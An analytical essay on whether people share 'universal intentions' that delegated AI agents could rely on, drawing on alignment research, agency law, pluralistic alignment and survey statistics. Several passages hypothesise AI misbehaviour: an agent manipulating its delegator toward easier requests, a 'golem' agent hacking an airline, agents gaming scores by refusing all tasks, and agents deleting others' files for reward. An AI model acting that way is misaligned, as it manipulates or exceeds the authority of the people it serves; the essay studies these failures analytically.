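Another way to defend the limit on authority against the gas leak example is to say that the neighbour had the authority all along, since the owner would obviously have given it to him. But this reply works against any counterexample. If authority covers whatever the delegator would have allowed, then "stay within your authority" just means "do what the delegator would allow". Everyone accepts that rule, but it gives an agent no guidance.

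Critics suspect that most supposedly universal intentions are like this. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) think that "alignment" works much like what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed reference that can rally people because each group gives it its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values until a developer has to turn the phrase into training data, which requires choosing somebody's interpretation.

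For several datasets, raters had to interpret the key terms themselves. One team at Anthropic had people try to provoke harmful answers from a model and deliberately did not define "harmful". Another left "helpful" and "harmless" for crowdworkers to interpret. In a third project, researchers asked raters how far they agreed that a text was aligned with a human value such as morality, again with no definition. Two raters who give the same score may therefore have different meanings in mind.

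LaCroix argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) that the preferences a group of people all share quickly dwindle as the group grows. He concludes that anything worth calling "human values" must be as abstract as justice or welfare, and too coarse to direct an AI system.

In terms of sets, let $P_i$ be the limits that person $i$ wants. Adding a person to the group can never enlarge the shared set:

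$$P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n \cap P_{n+1} \subseteq P_1 \cap P_2 \cap \dots \cap P_n$$

However, the set may stop shrinking before it is empty, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether it will. Unanimity is also a very strict test. If 99% of people want some limit, the chance that 100 people picked at random all want it is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Universalists therefore have a stronger case if they claim that nearly all delegators share an intention, rather than all of them.

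Someone could also write definitions for the words that raters are left to interpret. Kirk and colleagues call a project descriptive if raters interpret a word for themselves, and prescriptive if they are given a detailed meaning to apply. OpenAI's guidelines for judging book summaries were detailed enough to include a preference for the present tense. Guidelines reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Researchers at Baidu gave their raters precise definitions of coherence, informativeness and safety, and agreement was still low.

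Prescriptive agreement would be weak evidence for universal intentions in any case, because it comes from people following the same rulebook. Agreement among people without a rulebook would be better evidence. Kirk and colleagues classify the ways researchers have collected data and don't try to measure such agreement. Their argument therefore leaves open the possibility that people who disagree about "harm" in a joke or a political essay would agree about whether wiping a backup is harmful. Instructions can also avoid the word "harm". "Delete nothing outside the folder she named" leaves much less to interpretation than "do no harm", though it covers far fewer tasks.

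### Which humans?

The arguments so far would apply even to people with similar outlooks, but *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (Miller, 2022) starts from the fact that people's outlooks and interests conflict. Miller complains that AI researchers tend to picture either a single user or the whole of humanity, although most real cases fall in between.

One of Miller's examples is a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a curious toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Their wishes conflict, so the robot can't please them all. Another is an AI that advises an army platoon. The Pentagon bought it to win battles with few avoidable casualties, but it takes direction from a lieutenant and some sergeants who have their own careers and fears. Its advice also affects the ordinary soldiers, a few hundred enemies and a few thousand civilians.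 Miller asks whether such a system should follow whoever bought it, whoever uses it most or whoever it affects most.

Some researchers respond by designing models to accommodate disagreement, an approach called pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with fitting every model to a "Silicon Valley default". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one faithfully adopts a particular perspective, and a distributional one gives answers in the same proportions as a given population would.

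The forms are meant mainly for models that answer questions, and two of them transfer badly to delegated tasks. An agent can describe every reasonable view of what counts as an old document, but it can't both delete the lease and keep it. The office worker also wouldn't be happy to lose the lease because 30% of the population would have thrown it out. Steering fits delegation better, since the agent takes on the view of the person it works for. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) proposes steering for organisations that want a model to follow their own decision policies. In one of its tests, models that differed widely in how well they followed an organisation's policy reached similarly accurate decisions. Two people might therefore approve of everything an agent has done so far and still want it to decide on different grounds. The difference would show only when an unusual case came up.

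Some people who commented on Miller's essay replied that almost everyone shares certain preferences. One said that some changes would please almost everyone, such as curing someone dying of cancer, and also thought it fine for a near-term tool, such as a system that runs traffic lights, to serve its buyer. Another said that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death. Miller objected that many people regard death as natural and good, and that some groups openly favour human extinction. But he granted that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade.

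The reply is stronger for errands than for the future of civilisation, since even the fraudster and his honest neighbour agreed about the holiday photographs. LaCroix also accepts that alignment is more tractable when the objective is tightly specified and few people have a stake in it, as with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

But values do affect errands. Suppose someone asks an agent to get rid of the old books in the spare room. Many observant Jews would not want a worn-out prayer book thrown away, because tradition requires its burial, while the family next door might put one out with the newspapers. Both families would presumably object if the agent threw away something they held sacred, but they disagree about what is sacred.

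### Limits with exceptions built in

The demolition job suggests a form in which universal intentions might survive. "Unless the task is destruction, destroy nothing" is a conditional universal, a limit that everyone is supposed to want whenever a stated exception doesn't apply. If $L$ is the limit and $E(t)$ means that task $t$ falls under the exception, the claim is that for nearly every delegator $d$ and every task $t$,

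$$\neg E(t) \;\Rightarrow\; d \text{ wants } L \text{ in } t$$

The exception "unless the delegator wants otherwise" would make the formula true of any limit, even "never open a file on a Tuesday". The exception therefore has to be something an agent could check without already knowing what the delegator wants. "Unless the task is destruction" nearly meets this requirement, because an agent can usually recognise a demolition job. But the office worker's request needs a narrower rule, "destroy nothing beyond what the task calls for", and the agent can't apply that rule without knowing what she means by "old".

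Constructed preferences don't count against a conditional universal if people would construct the same answer, but they do make some of the exceptions in the table doubtful. For example, the house-sitter may saw through the panelling only if waiting would do worse damage. Judging which is worse means comparing damage to a wall with damage to a floor, and people's answers to this kind of comparison changed with the question. The exception for a delegator who has told the agent to ignore later orders doesn't require such a comparison.

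Conditional universals are also compatible with dependence on context, provided that designers treat them as defaults that an agent drops when it learns more, and don't expect to list every exception. To answer the charge that they are empty, these universals must state their limits and exceptions in words that people apply in roughly the same way. "Emergency" may well fail this test, while "the building is on fire" would pass.

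When a task affects only the person who delegated it, differences in people's values mostly don't undermine the claim that they share intentions. They become a serious objection when other people have something to lose. For example, a mother might tell the household robot to clear the living room while her teenager's half-finished model aeroplane is on the floor. Both may want the robot to destroy nothing that the task doesn't call for, but they may disagree about whether it calls for throwing out the aeroplane, and the robot has to decide whose answer counts.

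## Two views on which agents can do without shared intentions

A human cleaner who found the teenager's model aeroplane would probably put it on a shelf. She wouldn't need to know whether the mother and the teenager wanted the same thing, because cleaners don't throw away someone's half-finished work. Some researchers think AI agents should fill the gaps in a request the same way, using the norms of their role. Others think an agent should start out uncertain about what its delegator wants and learn it from her. Neither view begins with a list of universal intentions.

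### How the law reads an instruction

Lawyers have dealt with vague instructions for much longer than programmers have. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) summarises the US rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, and calls the delegator the "principal". An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done.

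Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, sets out when an agent's reading of the principal's instructions is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, the agent must follow that meaning, however odd. Otherwise the agent must read her words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the agent's duty to her. The agent also has authority to do acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives.

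Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol at the principal's expense, but has no authority to sell a house. In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul sends Adam to buy some books. The seller turns out to be Paul's enemy from school and slips in a clause requiring arbitration of any claim over the old bullying. Adam may sign a contract for the books, but not one with that clause. The example adapts a 2018 case in which a tax and estate-planning lawyer signed an arbitration agreement that came with a client's hospital admission form, and the court held that he had no authority to do so.

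These rules depend on what Adam could reasonably conclude about Paul, and don't require Paul to want what other people want. Deborah DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, explains in *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) that an agent must interpret instructions in light of what the principal wishes at the time the agent acts. The agent is an extension of the principal and doesn't substitute its own view of her best interests. In Gabriel's terms, the law gives her intentions priority over her interests.

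However, some duties apply to every agent, including acting loyally, staying within authority and not using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. These duties overlap with the universalists' candidate core. A principal can waive the duty of loyalty only for a specific act or a foreseeable type of act, and only after the agent has told her the material facts. With narrow exceptions, she can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even if they agreed otherwise. A written instrument can confer authority that outlasts the principal's loss of capacity. Such a document would have strengthened the legal position of Odysseus's crew, though they would still have had to argue that the Sirens' song took away his capacity.

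### Implied terms

The legal scholar Robert Sitkoff (2013) observes that a principal can rarely spell out what an agent should do in every future circumstance. Economists call a contract that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world a complete contingent contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody writes one. People can't foresee everything, thinking and drafting take time and money, and a court couldn't verify some of the facts that matter.

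Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete. Neither side intends it to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. People also leave gaps on purpose, so that they or a judge can fill them later with better information. Courts fill such gaps with implied terms, which bind the parties even though they are unwritten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward functions people write for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. They return to Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot with a vase in its path. A woman whose contract pays her by the box would walk around the vase, even if the contract had no term about vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs have in effect added a term to her contract.

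Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a robot would need to predict how the community around it would judge breaking the vase, because giving it a list of norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat predicting these judgments as a separate research programme from learning preferences, because a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves. The vase's owner may secretly hate it and still live among people who would blame the woman for breaking it.

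This is a conjecture about what a solution will need, and they did not build a system to test it. They also acknowledge that fines and lost jobs are hard to transfer to a machine. They suggest modeling guilt by having the agent count a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. The size of that loss would matter. Economists have shown that paying for what is easy to measure draws effort away from what isn't, which is one reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by their pupils' test scores. Similarly, an agent rewarded for every gigabyte it freed would have a reason to neglect its duty to leave other people's files alone.

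### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a person's preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. Preferences change with time and context, and people construct them from their reasons and values. They propose that the assistant instead meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated by all stakeholders. For narrower systems, they recommend task-specific criteria.

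This approach copes well with points the delegator hasn't decided. The office worker's agent would leave her backups alone because good assistants do, whether or not she has ever thought about backups. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out a danger in the obvious alternative, an agent that collects reward for satisfying each request. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $c_t$ is the request then in force, such an agent maximises

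$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

Since it also cares about rewards from future requests, it would gain by persuading her to ask for easier things. They describe their paper as a research agenda and don't claim a decisive argument for any one part of it.

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, proposes turning the legal standard into a score that measures whether an agent did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. For example, if you ask a friend for coffee, he will pour you a cup or buy one rather than bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger.

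The essay describes two types of failure. A "Dionysus" genie takes the request literally and produces something the user never wanted, such as a coffee plantation. A "golem" genie produces the right result by harmful means, such as hacking an airline to book a seat on a full flight. To catch both, testers would put an agent in a sealed copy of a real system and plant shortcuts that satisfy the words of a request but a reasonable person would reject. They could also give the same request in several contexts that call for different actions, and include some tasks that no agent could complete honestly.

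Scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would do. They would also have to account for unfinished work, since an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking endless questions. The essay proposes a design but reports no results, and it leaves people to judge what is reasonable.

### Learning from the delegator

The rival view treats what the delegator wants as an unknown that the agent has to estimate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and three colleagues gave this view a mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior. The researchers saw two flaws in using it to build a helper. First, a robot that adopted the goals of a man making his morning coffee would want coffee itself.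 Second, the method assumes that the man acts as he would if nobody were watching, but someone who wanted to teach the robot would slow down and show it where the spare coffee is.

They therefore describe a game with two players, a human and a robot. The human's preferences, $\theta$, come from a probability distribution that both players know, called the prior. The human also knows the actual value of $\theta$, but the robot doesn't. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$, so the robot can do reliably well only by finding out what the human wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves the robot's belief to follow from Bayes's rule:

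$$P(\theta \mid \text{what she does}) \;\propto\; P(\text{what she does} \mid \theta)\; P(\theta)$$

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that helps someone cook without knowing which recipe she has in mind. Both score 1 if they make the right dish.

A second example shows why a person might act differently because the robot is learning. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51 and the robot starts by considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this and assumed she was acting as if alone would conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9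 to her. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. An office worker might likewise need to know how her agent will interpret a request in order to word it well.

Intent alignment, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined, has the same aim but doesn't depend on this method. An agent that is uncertain about what a delegator wants may also value her corrections, so it might let her stop it without its designer having to assume that all delegators want that ability. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the results supporting this idea are mainly theoretical and hold only under certain conditions.

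### One request under both views

Suppose the office worker asks her agent to delete old documents to free up space, then boards a flight and can't answer questions. Her emails show that she calls anything from before 2020 "old". On both views, the agent should use her meaning. Under Section 2.02, a meaning the agent knows takes priority over what a reasonable person would think, and an agent that learns from her would use the same emails.

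The agent then has to decide whether to empty the recycle bin. Suppose some delegators want this done as part of the job, and it is worth 10 to each of them. The rest want to be able to recover their files, and for them it does 20 worth of damage. If $p$ is the probability that she wants the bin emptied, an agent that maximises her expected benefit will empty it when

$$10p > 20(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

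The delegator has emptied the bin herself in each of the last three weeks. Suppose people who want the bin emptied do it themselves in 80% of weeks, and people who don't want it emptied do it in 40%. Each week doubles the odds that she wants it emptied, so three weeks multiply them by eight. If the agent started by assuming that 30% of delegators want the bin emptied, its estimate that she does rises to about 77%, and it empties the bin.

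Now suppose that the technical staff at her firm never empty anyone's bin without a written request. An agent that follows the norms of the role leaves the files where they are, even if it has noticed her habit, because a reasonable assistant in that office would wait for a written request. An agent that infers her intentions treats the firm's practice as at most further evidence about what she wants.

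The two kinds of agent would again act differently if they found 60 gigabytes of a colleague's old videos in the shared folder. The office worker has complained about the videos for months and would be delighted if they were gone. An agent that cares only about what she wants has a reason to delete them, unless it thinks she would dread the argument that would follow. An agent that follows the norms of the role leaves them alone, since assistants don't destroy other people's work to please their employer.

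### Serving the delegator or serving society

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, name each of the goals at stake in the shared folder. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever it does to others. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Christiano's definition seems to them to cover only direct alignment, since an operator may want something that harms other people.

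One of their examples is Mark, who builds a system to keep people engaged on a social network and finds that it makes them more politically polarised. They count this as a failure of social alignment even if he carries on. If he is dismayed, it is also a failure of direct alignment, because the system has damaged something he cares about. Similarly, deleting the videos would fail the office worker's colleague in any case, but whether it would also fail the office worker depends on how she feels about her colleague.

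This distinction doesn't exactly match the one between the two views. A profession could adopt norms that served only its clients, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending their game to a robot that learns from several people with competing objectives. Direct alignment can also depend on norms. In another of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Tim is getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. and tells his phone to "call Jon". He means his brother Jonathan, but the phone calls his boss and wakes him. A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact so late.

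Social alignment requires some account of what society wants. Korinek and Balwit accept that society has no complete ranking of the options and propose a partial ordering instead. People may agree that $A$ is better than both $B$ and $C$ without agreeing on whether $B$ is better than $C$, and a socially aligned system must not contradict the rankings they agree on. For example, nearly everyone might prefer leaving the colleague's videos alone to secretly deleting them, but people might disagree about whether the agent may compress them.

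Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement. Like LaCroix, they expect larger groups to agree on less, but they think nearly everyone in the world agrees on some points, such as the need to avoid human extinction. They present these points as plausible examples and cite no survey. Social alignment therefore requires the kind of agreement that universalists claim exists, at least about how an agent should treat third parties.

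### What both views assume about people

The reasonable-person standard works in court partly because someone has the job of deciding what is reasonable. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered whether terms printed on packages of roof shingles bound homeowners whose roofers had opened the packages. According to the American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), the court cited a comment on section 2.02 about what it is "natural to assume" a principal wishes. An agent deciding whether to empty a bin has no court to consult, and the people it serves may disagree about what is natural to assume.

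The Genie coefficient essay concedes that people misunderstand requests more often the more they differ in age, culture and background. Human judges who differ in these ways could also disagree about which shortcuts a reasonable person would reject, and an agent's score would then depend on who judged it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe norms as "highly variable and deeply contextual" and would have the agent read the norms of the community it is in. But if an office worker in Leeds shares a folder with a colleague in Osaka, the agent would first have to choose which community's norms to read.

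This view still needs weaker agreement than universalists claim. People who want different things can agree about what an assistant could reasonably have understood. The office worker may have wanted the bin emptied and still think the agent was right to leave it, because she hadn't said so. The law sometimes relies on more agreement than this. DeMott justifies the default duty of loyalty partly on the ground that it probably matches what most principals expect. She offers this modest universal claim about delegators as a likelihood, without survey evidence.

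An agent that learns from its delegator has to assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a common model, in which the probability that someone makes a choice $c$ rises with its expected value to them:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves every probability the same. A woman who usually chooses what she wants therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and usually chooses against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a preference for simpler explanations can't rule out such absurd readings. People rule them out because they already believe that others mostly pursue what they value. The cooperative game also assumes that the human knows her own $\theta$, which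 is doubtful if she wouldn't work out her view on the recycle bin until someone asked.

The agent's starting estimate for a new delegator matters just as much. If it had assumed that 10% of people want the bin emptied, the same three weeks of evidence would have raised its estimate to only 47%, and it would have left the files alone. With these numbers, the decision depends on whether more than 20% of delegators want the bin emptied, which is a question about people in general. If the agent starts by giving a preference zero probability, no observation can raise that estimate.

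For acts as rare as wiping someone's backups, the agent is unlikely to have any evidence about a particular delegator, so it must rely almost entirely on its starting estimate. Someone who favours inference can still reject a shared core, because a starting estimate can also represent an evenly split population. But the agent would then have to find out separately whether each new delegator objects. If nearly everyone objected to losing their backups, the agent could assume so from the start and be right about almost every delegator.

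## What would count as a universal intention

Researchers could test whether nearly everyone objects to losing their backups, but first they have to decide what share of people counts as "nearly everyone" and what counts as objecting. Otherwise a universalist can dismiss anyone who disagrees as confused, and a critic can attribute any agreement to vague wording. Both sides need to say beforehand which results would show them wrong.

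### Four claims that could fail

The universalist position combines four claims, any of which could turn out false while the others hold.

One version of the claim is that people agree on limits for concrete tasks. Researchers can test this with vignettes, which are short cases that respondents judge. For example, respondents read that someone has asked an agent to delete old documents to free up space, and say whether the agent may also wipe the backups. A limit's endorsement rate for a task is the share of respondents who say the limit applies to it. If respondents split on cases like this, the claim fails, even if they all approve of careful agents in general.

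Universalists also claim that the agreement holds across cultures. This claim fails if almost everyone in Leeds endorses a limit for a task but only half the respondents in Osaka do.

A further claim is that people agree on what a rule requires in a particular case, as well as on its wording. Suppose 98% of respondents accept the rule "destroy nothing beyond what the task calls for", but only 55% think that the office worker's request calls for emptying the recycle bin. Two respondents picked at random would give the same answer about the rule 96% of the time ($0.98^2 + 0.02^2$). They would give the same answer about the bin, which is the answer an agent has to act on, only 50.5% of the time, barely more often than if they had tossed coins.

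Finally, people have to act on the limits they endorse. A delegator may say that an agent must always ask before erasing files, then switch off its questions because they slow her down. She may sincerely think losing files is bad but care more about saving time. The claim fails if people who endorse a limit regularly choose agents that break it, even when keeping to it would take little time or effort. Researchers also can't treat silence as approval. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model assess 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. In 79% of the conversations the model judged to have failed, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

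Miller uses the example of a household robot to question whether people agree about concrete tasks. Kirk and colleagues point to undefined words to question whether people agree about content. Slovic uses gamblers' choices to question whether a survey answer predicts a later choice. Universalists need all four claims to be true, so any one of these objections could defeat their position.

### Strict, statistical and conditional universals

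Anthropologists and linguists distinguish several meanings of "universal". In *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), the anthropologist Donald Brown defines an absolute universal as something found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, such as gossip or the use of tools. A near universal has a few known exceptions. Making fire is a near universal because there are good reports of a very few peoples who used fire without knowing how to make it. One of his conditional universals is that if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, it prefers the right.

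Brown calls a trait a statistical universal if it turns up in unrelated societies at a rate well above chance. For example, the word for the pupil of the eye refers to a little person in a surprising number of unrelated languages. This standard is too weak for delegation. If 600 out of 1,000 people endorse a limit, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but an agent that assumed everyone wanted the limit would be wrong about the other 400. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Cultural Universals* instead requires a statistical universal to exceed a threshold fixed in advance. This suits delegation better because a designer can set a higher threshold where mistakes do more damage.

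Let $e(L,t)$ be the endorsement rate of limit $L$ for task $t$, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. As before, $E(t)$ marks a task that falls under a stated exception. For every task $t$, the three kinds of universal then require:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{strict:} \quad & e(L,t) = 1 \\
\text{statistical:} \quad & e(L,t) \ge \tau \\
\text{conditional:} \quad & e(L,t) \ge \tau \ \text{ unless } E(t)
\end{aligned}$$

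A limit counts as universal only if people endorse it for every task, not just on average. An average rate of 95% over twenty tasks could mean that everybody endorses the limit for nineteen of them and nobody does for the twentieth. Averages over countries can have the same problem.

A single dissenter would refute the strict version, but no data could show it to be true, because nobody can examine every possible delegator. It is therefore not necessarily the most scientific of the three. The linguist Matthew Dryer makes the same argument about languages in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals* (1998). He calls a hypothesis falsifiable if some conceivable data would show it to be false, and testable if other conceivable data would also show it to be true. A claim about every possible language is falsifiable but not testable, because nobody can examine languages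 that died unrecorded or never arose.

Statistical claims can be tested. For example, one claim is that languages that put the verb after the subject and object nearly always have postpositions, so their speakers say the equivalent of "the table on". Dryer counted groups of related verb-final languages, each group about the size of a branch of the Indo-European family. He found 112 groups with postpositions and 7 with prepositions, and postpositions were more common in all six regions of the world. If there were no real preference, the chance of the same type being more common in all six regions would be 1 in 32.

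Another claim was that languages which put the object before the verb tend to put adjectives before nouns. It failed, with 62 language groups for it and 96 against. But in Eurasia alone, the count was 28 to 6 in its favour. A linguist who had studied only Eurasian languages would have had good evidence for a universal that the other five regions contradict. A survey of delegators in a few similar countries could likewise suggest a universal intention that people elsewhere don't share.

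Evans and Levinson (2009), in *The myth of language universals*, are more sceptical. They report that as linguists examine more languages, supposedly absolute universals tend to turn out to be only statistical. For example, linguists once proposed that every language makes a sentence negative by adding something to it, as English adds "not", but classical Tamil does it by leaving out the tense marking. The claims that survive are often trite. Every spoken language has vowels in the phonetic sense, but speech would scarcely be audible without them, and sign languages have none. "Stay within your authority" might hold in every survey for a similarly trivial reason. Evans and Levinson note that nearly all research in the field now concerns conditional tendencies, which are claims that languages with one feature usually have another. Claims about intentions probably have to take this form too.

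### Related cultures and borrowed habits

Societies that share ancestors or borrow from one another are not independent evidence. Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed conditional universals of grammar on a large database of languages. When they treated every language as independent, the data supported 174 of the universals. After they allowed for common descent and contact between neighbours, the number fell to 89. Only 60 also passed a second analysis of whether the paired features had tended to change together as languages evolved.

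Britain, Australia and Canada share a language and a legal tradition, so a survey that finds agreement among them hasn't produced three independent results. Even respondents who share neither may have learned from using the same operating system that a computer should ask before it erases a file. A limit that spread with software could still be universal, since Brown counts the spread of ancient and useful inventions as one cause of universals. But it would tell us little about people who had never used the software. Brown thinks that comparing even two societies can be highly suggestive if they are very different. His example is the film of Australian prospectors meeting New Guinea highlanders in the 1930s, two groups whose common traits are hard to explain by borrowing.

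The proposals that did best in Verkerk and colleagues' tests rank features, and 24 of 30 passed both analyses. One of them is that no language has a special form for two things unless it also has a plural. Only 8 of 72 proposals linking word order to another part of grammar passed. Delegation might have similar rankings. Anyone who objects to an agent archiving the 2019 lease presumably also objects to it erasing the lease. People could share this ranking even if they differ greatly in how much they care about losing files and in which actions they find acceptable. Researchers could refute it by finding enough people who object to archiving but not to erasing.

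Brown also describes universal pools, limited sets of options from which every society makes its own selection, as each language selects its sounds from a finite range. If delegators everywhere chose from the same six limits but chose differently, a designer would know which settings to offer but not how to set them. Finding people in every country who want a given limit would not show that every individual wants it, which matters because an agent works for individuals. Brown points out that every society has music, although not every individual makes any.

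### Counting limits and counting people

Agreement on each limit separately does not guarantee agreement on the whole list. Suppose that 95% of people endorse each of ten limits, and that whether someone endorses one is independent of whether they endorse another. The share who endorse all ten is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Four in ten people would therefore reject at least one of the ten limits, even though each has near-universal support. About 74% would accept all six limits in the universalist's candidate core. For 95% of people to accept all ten limits, about 99.5% would need to endorse each one.

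If 95% of people accept each of ten limits, the share who accept all ten depends on how the rejections overlap. It is 95% if the same 5% reject every limit, but only 50% if a different 5% reject each one. Independent rejections give a figure in between. The separate rates are the same in every case, so researchers also have to report how many respondents accept all ten. A low figure isn't necessarily a serious problem for a designer, since the average person rejects only half a limit, but it would be false to say that nearly everyone shares all ten.

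A survey with no dissenters doesn't prove unanimity either. If a share $p$ of the population rejects a limit, the chance that a random sample of $n$ people contains none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5% gives the largest share that the survey leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 respondents dissents, the true rate of dissent could still be as high as about 1%, according to the statistical rule of three. For an agent with a million users, that would be 10,000 people who don't want the limit. Lowering the figure to 0.1% takes 3,000 respondents, again with no dissenter.

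The calculation also assumes random sampling, and volunteers on a survey website are not a random sample of delegators. Generalizing about cultures is even harder because there are fewer of them to sample. If researchers found no exception in 20 unrelated cultures, up to about 14% of cultures could still be exceptions. Evans and Levinson estimate that even linguists have only 300 to 400 groups of related languages to work with. If 300 groups all had some feature and were as good as a random sample of possible languages, 1% of possible languages could still lack it.

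### Agreement that chance can produce

Researchers often report how frequently two raters give the same answer, but this figure can be high even when neither rater has read the question. Suppose two raters each tick "the limit applies" independently and at random 95% of the time. They both tick it in $0.95^2 = 90.25\%$ of cases and both leave it blank in $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$, so they agree 90.5% of the time.

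Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce given how often each rater says yes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The bored respondents' observed rate equals their chance rate, so their kappa is $(0.905 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) = 0$.

Agreement and kappa differed widely for some labels in Potts and Sudhof's study, where the raters were the AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, not people. On whether the chatbot had asked for feedback, Potts and Sudhof report agreement of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, and a kappa of 0.09. Figures like these arise when a label is very rare. If each model had applied the label to 22 conversations out of 10,000, and only two of those were the same, they would have agreed on 99.6% of the conversations,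 nearly always that the label didn't apply, and kappa would have been 0.09. On whether the user had given positive feedback, agreement was also 1.00 but kappa was 0.81. A label for replies that over-delivered, which sounds close to exceeding an instruction, had agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.10.

A low kappa can't refute a universal intention. If almost everybody endorses a limit for every task in a survey, the agreement expected by chance is also high, and kappa can be close to zero. This is known as the kappa paradox. If everyone always says yes, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. High raw agreement can't confirm a universal intention either, because much of it may be expected by chance.

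The remedy is to include tasks to which the limit should not apply, such as demolition jobs in a survey about destruction. Suppose two respondents judge 100 tasks, of which about half are exceptions. They agree that the limit applies to 47 and doesn't apply to 48, and they disagree about the other five. They would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is $(0.95 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.9$. Someone who ticks every box can't produce this result. The result is also better evidence for a conditional universal, because the respondents agree about the exceptions as well as the limit.

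### Where the disagreement comes from

When answers differ, their pattern can show which position is closer to the truth. Suppose Ann and Ben rate from 0 to 100 how important it is that an agent ask before taking an irreversible step, once when it is deleting documents and once when it is booking travel. These three sets of ratings have the same average and the same amount of variation:

| Source of the variation | Ann, documents | Ann, travel | Ben, documents | Ben, travel |
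|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Person | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Person-by-task interaction | 90 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

In the top row, Ann and Ben agree that documents call for more caution. In the middle row, Ann is more cautious than Ben overall. In the bottom row, neither person is more cautious overall and neither task calls for more caution on average, but each person worries about a different task. Perhaps Ann has an audit coming up and Ben once paid for a flight he couldn't change.

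Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and is 900 in each row. With many respondents from several cultures, researchers can divide it into parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{culture}} + \sigma^2_{\text{person}} + \sigma^2_{\text{culture}\times\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{person}\times\text{task}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{person}}$ covers differences between people in the same culture, and the culture-by-task term covers differences between cultures in which tasks worry people. To estimate these terms, researchers need every respondent to judge several tasks, and some of them twice. If Ann gives 90 today and 50 next month, researchers who interviewed her only once would count her wavering as a special concern about documents.

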